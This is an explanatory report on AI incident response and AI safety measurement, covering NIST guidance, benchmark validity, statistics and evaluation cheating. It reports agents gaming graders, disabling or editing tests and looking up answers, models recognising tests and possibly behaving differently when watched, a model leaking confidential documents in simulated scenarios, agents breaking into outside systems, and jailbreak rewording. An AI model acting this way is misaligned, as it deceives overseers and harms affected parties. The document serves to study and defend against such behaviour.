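Mitiga's executive complains more broadly that the guideline is for AI developers and offers little to the organisations that their agents break into. None of the victims on the executive's list was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Another objection in the article is that the recommended monitoring leaves out accounts and access tokens, which a victim could use to trace an agent's actions. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the broader complaint is partly justified. The guideline recommends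 that developers notify victims and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but it does not explain how a victim can detect an agent or what evidence to keep.

### A plan to split the guidance in two

NIST may fill some of these gaps when it revises SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. On 2 November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, an account of the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists the revision as a main area of future work.

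According to MeriTalk, NIST might divide the material into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, such as an attacker corrupting the data behind the hospital's chatbot. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, which could include the chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice when nobody had attacked it. NIST staff had already presented two categories of AI incident in their workshop slides, *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

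The division makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different responses. A security team can remove an intruder and close the gap they used, but when a chatbot gives bad advice, there may be no intruder. Its operator has to find out why the model gave that answer and whether it will do so again. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants said this can be difficult because an AI system may respond differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. They also warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services.

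Some events would belong in both parts. If an agent in a test breaks into another company's system without instructions, the event is an unintended action for its developer and an ordinary break-in for the other company. The developer has the records of what the agent did, while the victim knows what the agent damaged. Participants wanted common formats for reporting incidents and clearer duties in contracts, which would help the two companies combine their evidence. They also noted that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information.

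NIST has set no deadlines for any of this work, and has not yet committed itself to writing Part B.

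## Why is safety hard to state as something measurable?

In its risk framework, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and in its draft guideline on misuse, it asks developers to measure how much a model could help an attacker. Neither document provides a test. Writing one means turning a sentence about safety into questions, grades and a number, which loses some of the original meaning.

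### From a claim to a score

To show that "the model gives no meaningful help to someone making a chemical weapon", a developer has to make at least five decisions.

1. Define help. If they count any correct fact about dangerous chemicals, a school textbook would fail. They decide to count only information that a person could not find in a day with a search engine. This leaves out other kinds of help, such as saving weeks of reading or spotting a mistake.
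2. Choose the user. They imagine someone with school chemistry and no laboratory training, because such people are common. The test then ignores the trained chemist who lacks one piece of knowledge and may be more dangerous.
3. Choose the questions. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the staff write 200 questions about the stages of such a project. Written answers cannot show whether the user could carry them out. The model also gets the questions one at a time, whereas a real user might spread harmless-looking requests over months.
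4. Choose the grader. Expert chemists are expensive, so the staff write a marking guide and have another AI model apply it. The guide covers only the kinds of help its writers thought of, and the grader may mistake a confident wrong answer for a useful one.
5. Set a score. They decide that a model passes if it gives meaningful help on fewer than 5% of the questions. Chemistry cannot supply that figure, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

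Model A then helps with eight of the 200 questions (4%) and passes, while model B helps with twelve (6%) and fails. But if A's eight answers all concern the stage where amateurs usually get stuck, and B's twelve are scattered over minor points, the test has passed the more dangerous model.

Even the wording of the questions can change a safety test's result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on testing of the early 2026 model, Anthropic reported that the model reliably refused plain requests about making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when testers reworded the same requests.

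An uplift study stays closer to the original claim. Researchers give people a harmless stand-in task and compare those who have the model with those who do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Researchers running an uplift study still have to choose the participants, the task, and how large a difference counts as meaningful.

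### Construct, internal and external validity

A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or safety. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about that property. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of traits such as personality.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

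To find such evidence, the developer could ask chemists whether the 200 questions cover every important stage of the project, a property called content validity. It could also compare the test scores with results from an uplift study and with scores from an ordinary chemistry exam. The test scores should agree with the uplift results, but not too closely with the exam scores. If models that do well in the exam always look dangerous in the test, the test may only be measuring how much chemistry they know.

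Internal validity concerns whether a score reflects the property being measured or some quirk of the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on benchmarks for bias and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with answer options and 99% without them. The two formats also need different grading methods, so the wording alone may not explain the gap, but a published score combines the effects of both.

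External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes an "evaluation gap" between testing before release and real-world performance. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

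Bean and colleagues looked at benchmarks of every kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 that deal with safety, including bias and privacy. They searched a preprint library and the papers of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for "benchmark" combined with words such as "safety", "fairness" or "red teaming". They then checked the abstracts by hand and analysed benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, which happened after about 160. They continued to 210 to make sure.

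| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Relies on isolated, single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| Tests only known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Uses a pass-or-fail rate as its main or only result | 166 | 79% |
| States which risks it does not cover | 72 | 34% |
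| Distinguishes between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

The 38% figure means that most of the benchmarks rest on their designers' own idea of harm. An established framework can be vague too, but using one would let outsiders check a benchmark against something its designers did not write. The 68% figure matters more for some harms than for others. A single exchange may show whether a model reveals a private address, but it can hardly show whether a chatbot gradually manipulates a lonely user.

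Yu and colleagues warn that their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. They stopped collecting when the patterns repeated, which is a good way to find the types of weakness in a field but a less reliable way to estimate how common each one is. But the main shares are so lopsided that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern.

### Safety depends on the setting

Alur and colleagues report that researchers at their workshop could not settle on one concise definition of safety, but agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water causes a small nuisance in a laboratory, but may do real harm in the home of someone who needs assistance.

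Safety engineers treat safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts interact. An accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed. On this view, a benchmark score is necessary information, but it describes a component and cannot establish that a hospital's chatbot is safe for its patients.

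A model's measured safety can depend on the software around it. Developers often put a model inside a scaffold, software that might split up a task or have several copies of the model work on it. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, largely because it dropped the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy benchmark, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better, so a rule based on the average effect would have been wrong for both models.

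Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer interface. Some kinds of misuse appeared there that were rare or absent in text conversations, and the company concluded that its usual safety training was probably less effective in that setting.

The mix of requests also affects the risk. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment:

Estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

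The paper's appendix applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. The model refused similar shares of the benchmark's requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests about violence or extremism (84.8%). But sexual requests were much more common in a large collection of real conversations, making up 5.93% of it, compared with 0.79% for violent ones. Per 1,000 requests of all kinds, the formula therefore gives about 11.5 harmful answers to sexual requests and 1.2 to violent ones. A school and a hospital would each receive a different mix of requests.

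One remedy is to test the whole product where people will use it. NIST tried something like this in the ARIA pilot, combining several types of data about each application in an index called CoRIx. It still plans to work on weighting the indicators, carrying uncertainty through to the final result and covering a wider range of contexts. A developer whose model runs in thousands of products also cannot afford a field trial for each of them.

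### Harms that nobody has listed

NIST's face recognition tests need to count only two kinds of error. Safety is harder to measure because it means the absence of harm, and nobody can write a complete list of harms to look for. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only two had designs that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour.

The Singapore Consensus describes a case from April 2025 in which OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. It also notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products, so a small team's failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

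It helps to search in an open-ended way, by using programs that generate unusual prompts or asking outsiders to attack the system however they like. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes another method, in which a developer takes real conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and checks the results for problems. The developer doesn't have to guess which situations will cause trouble, because the test situations come from real users.

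Replaying old conversations with a new model works less well for testing AI agents. To replay an agent's task faithfully, testers may have to reconstruct the files, websites and accounts as they were at the time. Old conversations also cannot include uses that people will invent only once the new model makes them possible.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Even with a complete list of a model's possible actions, people would disagree about which ones are harmful. In some of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 worked inside an organisation that was concealing serious wrongdoing, such as knowingly contaminating a public water supply. The model occasionally leaked confidential documents to regulators or the press. Anthropic classes this as unintended behaviour and a continuing risk, but people who drink the contaminated water might well consider a leak the safest thing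 the model could have done.

People also disagree about ordinary chatbot replies. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in them than white and liberal participants did. A benchmark that keeps only the majority's rating may leave out the opinions of the people most exposed to the harm. For hate speech, the rating can also depend on who is speaking and to whom, which a list of isolated sentences does not record.

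Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state whose values they used, involve the people affected and, where appropriate, preserve the disagreement in the results. For example, a report could give separate figures for each group of raters. This makes the measurement more honest, but a company still has to decide whether to release the model. If one group finds 2% of the answers harmful and another finds 9%, somebody has to choose which figure to use in that decision.

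### Models that recognise a test

Safety is hard to measure partly because AI models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the test result is weak evidence of how it will behave for customers. It might behave better in the test because it is being watched, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

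In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then showed them to each model with questions such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

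This measurement also has validity problems. Asking a model whether something is a test may introduce that idea into its answer, and the answer could be dishonest. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

Testers also cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research, and Anthropic published the results. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it was better at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, against 72% for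 Opus 4.5. The institute found no sabotage, but warned that the model's ability to recognise tests complicated the finding.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model. It had found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but it had seen so much explicit discussion of being tested that it did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

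Some of the evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments on the model's internal signals. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the signals linked to being tested, and safety-related behaviour shifted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these signals from what a model writes or does, and notes that published reports use different metrics for them. High awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it does not prove that the model was pretending.

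Testers can remove clues that models could use to tell they are being tested, replay real conversations or examine a model's internal signals. Outsiders rarely have the access to commercial models that examining internal signals requires. Realistic tests also have to keep improving because models are getting better at recognizing them. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a recognition score next to each safety result, which would at least help readers judge how cautious to be.

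### Tests age faster than standards

At ISO's usual pace, a standard begun in March 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku was new, would be due in 2027, several generations of models later.

AI tests become less informative when developers tune their models to do well on a popular benchmark or when test questions leak into training data. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all get nearly full marks and it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is especially a problem in tests for dangerous abilities. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks the ability, but once models score highly, the test cannot show whether they are slightly or extremely dangerous.

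The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this happened to Anthropic's formal tests. He thinks a developer whose model aces every test for a property should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. He says Anthropic acknowledged the confusion and proceeded largely on impressions.

A standards body can avoid some of this by standardising the procedure and letting the questions change. It could specify how to choose test items, how to record the model's version and settings, and how to check the grader, while a laboratory replaces the questions every few months. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a step in this direction by the international network of government institutes, which published a list of key practices and unresolved questions. But changing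 the questions makes results harder to compare across years. If this year's set is harder than last year's, a falling failure rate might mean that models have become safer or that fewer of them can do the dangerous task at all.

### The case for a measurement science

Many researchers conclude that AI needs its own metrology, the science of measurement. A grocery scale's accuracy can be traced through a chain of comparisons to a reference standard, but safety scores have nothing similar behind them. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

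The Singapore Consensus calls for better benchmarking methods and for reports that record the system's version, its environment, the task, how testers drew out its abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour with a risk. NIST is working on the same problem. The institute's list of open questions in measurement science, as NIST presents it, begins with validity, and NIST's consortium now has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

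*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that the wider the gap between a measurement and a claim, the stronger the justification needs to be. A score on textbook algebra questions is good evidence of skill at textbook algebra, but a claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs more support, and a claim about trustworthiness needs even more.

Yu and colleagues show how an evaluator might bridge such a gap with rough arithmetic. They imagine a chatbot service that receives about 3.65 million requests a year. Roughly 1% of requests are attempts to get around safeguards, the model fails in 0.6% of such attempts involving copyright, about 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is around $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000 because they trust only the order of magnitude. They had no figure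 for how many of the attempts concern copyright, so they assumed that all of them do.

Some safety researchers object to this kind of calculation altogether, arguing that a chain of probabilities cannot capture the complicated interactions between people and machines that cause AI accidents. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and that engineers there treat their estimates as incomplete, use them to find the largest risks, and add a safety margin. This reply is reasonable for harms with some track record, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted chemical attacks.

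### Narrow properties

Another response is to specify a narrower requirement than safety as a whole. Alur and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit and a small drone that never hits the ceiling. An engineer can write such a rule precisely and sometimes prove mathematically that a system obeys it. The check on whether a hospital's agent can open the payroll tests a rule of this kind.

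Formal verification, which means proving that a system has a given property, becomes impractical for very large systems and requires a property that can be stated exactly. "The drone stays below three metres" is exact enough, but "the chatbot never gives cruel advice" is not. Engineers can instead use statistical guarantees or monitor the system while it runs, though a monitor often has no independent way to check whether an output is correct.

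Narrow properties suit standards because two laboratories can check them and agree. But a system can meet such a standard and still be unsafe, just as a car can obey the speed limit and still hit a pedestrian. Someone has to argue that a particular set of properties is enough to make a system safe for a particular use.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an explicit argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars, uses this approach. A company might argue that its car is safe on certain roads in certain weather, and support this with simulations, road tests, maintenance plans and an account of what happens when a sensor fails.

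For the chemical weapons example, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model adds little to what a novice can already do | An uplift study with a harmless stand-in task | The study may not cover experts |
| The safeguards block most of the remaining help | Red-teaming by outside specialists | Attackers may try harder or for longer |
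| The model did not hide its abilities during testing | Recognition scores and checks of internal signals | Methods are still immature |
| The developer will notice and stop misuse after release | Monitoring records and response drills | Useless if anyone can download the model |

The conclusion does not have to rest on a single score, and a critic can dispute one row without dismissing the rest. The format also reveals assumptions that a benchmark hides. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case built on a test the model can easily recognise must allow that the model may behave differently in real use.

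However, the evidence in each row still comes from tests with the weaknesses described above. Yu and colleagues report another objection, that safety cases cannot replace risk modelling because they do not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. A developer can add such estimates, but the format does not supply them. It also does not specify how strong the evidence must be, so an assessor has to decide when an argument is good enough.

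The developer also writes the safety case and has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Boeing's argument about the military tanker had a claim, reasoning and real evidence. An assessor could have found the flaw only by asking whether the airliner's subsystem was the same as the tanker's.

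## How does NIST say a language model should be tested?

Developers get much of their evidence about a model from automated benchmarks, in which a program sets the tasks and marks the answers. On 30 January 2026 the institute released a draft guideline on how to run them, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since, but in a July document on best practices, the international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), already refers evaluators to the draft for advice on testing agents.

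The guideline is for technical staff who test AI systems, whether they work for the developer, a customer or an outside laboratory. It covers only automated benchmarks, not red-teaming by people, uplift studies or field trials. The institute expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when grading is subjective, the situation keeps changing or a person works alongside the model.

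### From an objective to a report

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two language models for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Under practice 1.1 of the draft, the hospital first writes down what it wants to measure and how it will use the result. The question must be specific enough for a test to answer, such as which model more often gives the right adult dose, rather than which is better at medicine. The hospital also has to decide whether it cares about average or worst-case behaviour, since a model with a slightly better average might still make a fatal mistake. The draft describes measuring the worst case as an emerging practice.

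Next it chooses a benchmark (1.2) and records what the benchmark measures and whether that is what the hospital wants to know or only a proxy for it. A medical licensing exam would be a proxy. Two hundred questions from the hospital pharmacy's inbox would be a more direct measure and less likely to be in the models' training data.

The protocol (2.1) covers every setting that could change the score, such as the prompt's wording, the tools the model may use, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and how the grader marks an answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four design principles: comparability between models, external validity, cost control and getting the best performance out of a model. These principles can conflict. If the hospital writes a special prompt for each model, it learns what each can do at its best,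 but the models are simpler to compare if they all get the same prompt. A model also tends to score better when it reasons for longer, but this costs more and may be no use to a patient who expects an answer in seconds. Smith reports that the institute considers internet access an especially important setting, because a model may look up the answers.

While it runs the test, the hospital tracks its results (2.3) and looks for bugs (2.4), such as a grader that accepts "500 mg" but rejects "0.5 g". The Princeton researchers found that errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, made agents look overconfident when they were right. The National Fair Housing Alliance had similar trouble when it tested how language models recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who audited the raw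 data found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

The last three practices concern analysis and reporting. The hospital should state how uncertain its scores are (3.1), share details of the test, perhaps including the result for each question (3.2), and limit its claims to what it tested (3.3). For example, it could report that model A correctly answered 80% of 200 questions about adult doses, with a given prompt and no internet access, but that result would not support a claim that model A is safe for patients. The draft also describes publishing transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did) as an emerging practice.

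The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and includes too little about reliability. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and always fails on the same ones, its operator can give those to a person, but if it fails on different tasks each time, nobody knows when to step in. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. They want NIST to require repeated runs, which the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

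NFHA and 17 other organisations ask for explicit tests for discrimination and for advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that benchmark results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address tests used for certification.

An evaluator can already meet some of these requests under the draft, for instance by choosing to measure discrimination as its objective under practice 1.1, but as with the risk framework, it doesn't have to.

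### Two meanings of accuracy

The institute and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), on 19 February 2026. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The hospital's 200 questions are a sample of the thousands that patients will send, so the hospital mostly wants to know the model's generalised accuracy.

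The usual way to express the uncertainty is a standard error:

SE = s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary from question to question. If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the model gets a proportion p right, s is about √(p × (1 − p)). A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the model's average score.

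Model A answers 160 of the hospital's 200 questions correctly, or 80%. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Model B answers 154 correctly, or 77%, with a standard error of about 3.0 points. If the hospital treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the 3-point gap is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −5 to +11 points.

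But both models answered the same questions, and the hospital can use that.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 140 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 26 |

The 166 questions on which the models did equally well are no evidence that either is better. A paired analysis scores each question +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The average is (20 − 14) ÷ 200, again 3 points, but the standard error is now √((34 ÷ 200 − 0.03²) ÷ 200), or about 2.9 points. The interval is narrower, from about −3 to +9 points, but still includes zero.

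Neither analysis establishes that A is better on the wider population of questions. They don't show that the models are equally good either, since the paired result is also consistent with A being 8 points better. If the pattern of answers stayed the same, the hospital would need about 720 questions for the paired interval to exclude zero.

### Why asking again is not enough

It would be easier to put the same 200 questions to each model ten times than to write more. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so repetition removes some of the luck. How much it helps depends on where the variation comes from:

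SE² = V_between ÷ n + V_within ÷ (n × k)

- V_between = how much the model's chance of a right answer varies from one question to another
- V_within = how much its results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly
- k = the number of attempts at each question

For model A, suppose V_between is 0.12 and V_within is 0.04. With one attempt per question, the standard error is the 2.8 points found above. Collecting 2,000 answers reduces it to 2.5 points if they come from ten attempts at each of the 200 questions, or to 0.9 points if they come from one attempt at each of 2,000 different questions. Repeating the original 200 questions endlessly would still leave a standard error of about 2.4 points, because the hospital might have happened to pick easy questions, and repetition does not correct for that.

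Benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark, so only the V_within part of the formula counts. The correct standard error in this example is 1.4 points with one attempt and 0.4 with ten. NIST also found in practice that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, though evaluators can gain some precision from extra attempts.

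### Modelling ability and difficulty

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. A simple textbook version looks like this:

log(p_ij ÷ (1 − p_ij)) = a_j − d_i, with d_i ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- p_ij = the probability that language model j answers question i correctly
- a_j = the ability of language model j
- d_i = the difficulty of question i
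- σ² = the variance of the difficulties, which follow a bell curve centred on zero

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. "Generalised" refers to this use of odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that the equation combines fixed abilities with randomly distributed difficulties. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty and a 35% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. To estimate generalised accuracy, the evaluator averages these chances over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including those that no question in the benchmark has.

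NIST tried the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The GLMMs gave much the same accuracy figures as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a model that ranks higher on a leaderboard might not do better on new questions.

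The difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would get wrong. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had almost the same average score, about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about simple tables, models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On "Formal Fallacies", a logic task, their answers to the same question varied more. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report a similar distinction.

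The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, which would be wrong if one model were unusually good at chemistry. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. The British AI Security Institute has developed a related method, HiBayES, for results that fall into groups, such as repeated attempts at questions within several subjects.

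No statistical method can repair a badly chosen sample, however. The formulas for generalised accuracy assume the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, but benchmark writers seldom choose them that way. If the hospital's pharmacists picked the 200 questions they found most interesting, the standard error would not be a reliable guide to the model's accuracy on less interesting ones.

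### When the model finds the answers

A score can also be wrong because the model saw the test questions in training. An agent may instead use its tools to find a solution during the test, which Hamin and Edelman call "solution contamination" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study the institute published in late 2025. They call it "grader gaming" when an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. They count both as cheating, even if the agent broke no stated rule, because the score no longer measures the intended skill.

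The institute searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations. People could not read them all, so it gave them to AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and the institute counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case in the results.

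| Benchmark and task | How agents cheated | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: find a secret string by breaking into software | Searched the web for the string or a walkthrough | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix a real software bug | Looked up a later version of the code, with the bug fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix a real software bug | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
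| CVE-Bench, in a private version: exploit a particular flaw in a server | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, an agent had to use a known flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. It sent the server random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

If the institute had marked all these runs as failures, the average score across its runs would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, and by nearly 5 points on CVE-Bench. The effect on a single model can be larger. One OpenAI model passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by writing code to suit the tests, which raised its score by about one point, enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

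These rates are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed cases. The 4.8% comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so it is better evidence of faults in those tasks than of how often agents cheat. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, according to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*. Every model in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests that would grade their work, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

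NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. The models in the study are now more than a year old, so newer ones may cheat more often, unless evaluators have closed the loopholes.

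### How to catch it and prevent it

In NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the institute starts by recommending that testers read transcripts. Spot checks can easily miss something that happens in one run out of 300, so it recommends using AI reviewers that flag too much at first and having people sort out the false alarms. The AI reviewers did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what to ignore.

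The institute now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites. It also suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about and removing files that give away the answer. Its staff learned to remove such files after leaving a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could open.

Stricter test conditions are not always better. A real attacker can use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate how much a model could help one. If an agent crashes a server by an unintended route, it hasn't shown the skill being tested, but it has still caused the crash, so an evaluator worried about misuse should probably record the run separately instead of only marking it as a failure.

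Clear instructions help too. The institute's old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up more details about the vulnerability, but did not say plainly that they had to exploit it. The new prompt lets them download and inspect the source code, as a human researcher would, but forbids them to look up exploits or to crash the server by means other than that vulnerability. Evaluators then have to enforce these rules, because otherwise a model that ignores them scores better than one that follows them. They can discard runs that break the rules or have another model mark those runs as failures.

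Finally, the institute wants benchmark designers to state which tools and websites an agent may use. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not specify whether agents should have internet access. The institute had been running the benchmark with access, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without.

### Data that developers never see

NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. It deals with contamination by keeping the test data secret, as NIST's face recognition tests do. Outside organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on it. The programme began with three tests in which a model receives images with text and must write an answer. Lower scores are better on all three. In August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single unnamed "example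 model".

| Test | What the model has to decide | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether an electrical measurement shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error: 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether a set of genetic variants in a region has been identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate: 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost: 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

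The genome score is very bad. If the metric is the plain average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, a coin toss should score about 0.5. The interval shows that the model's poor result was not just bad luck with the sample.

None of the three tests measures whether a model is safe. The public safety test, for example, measures how well a model recognises emergencies. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Keeping data secret also means that outsiders cannot check the answer key for mistakes, as the Princeton researchers did with τ-bench.

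### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

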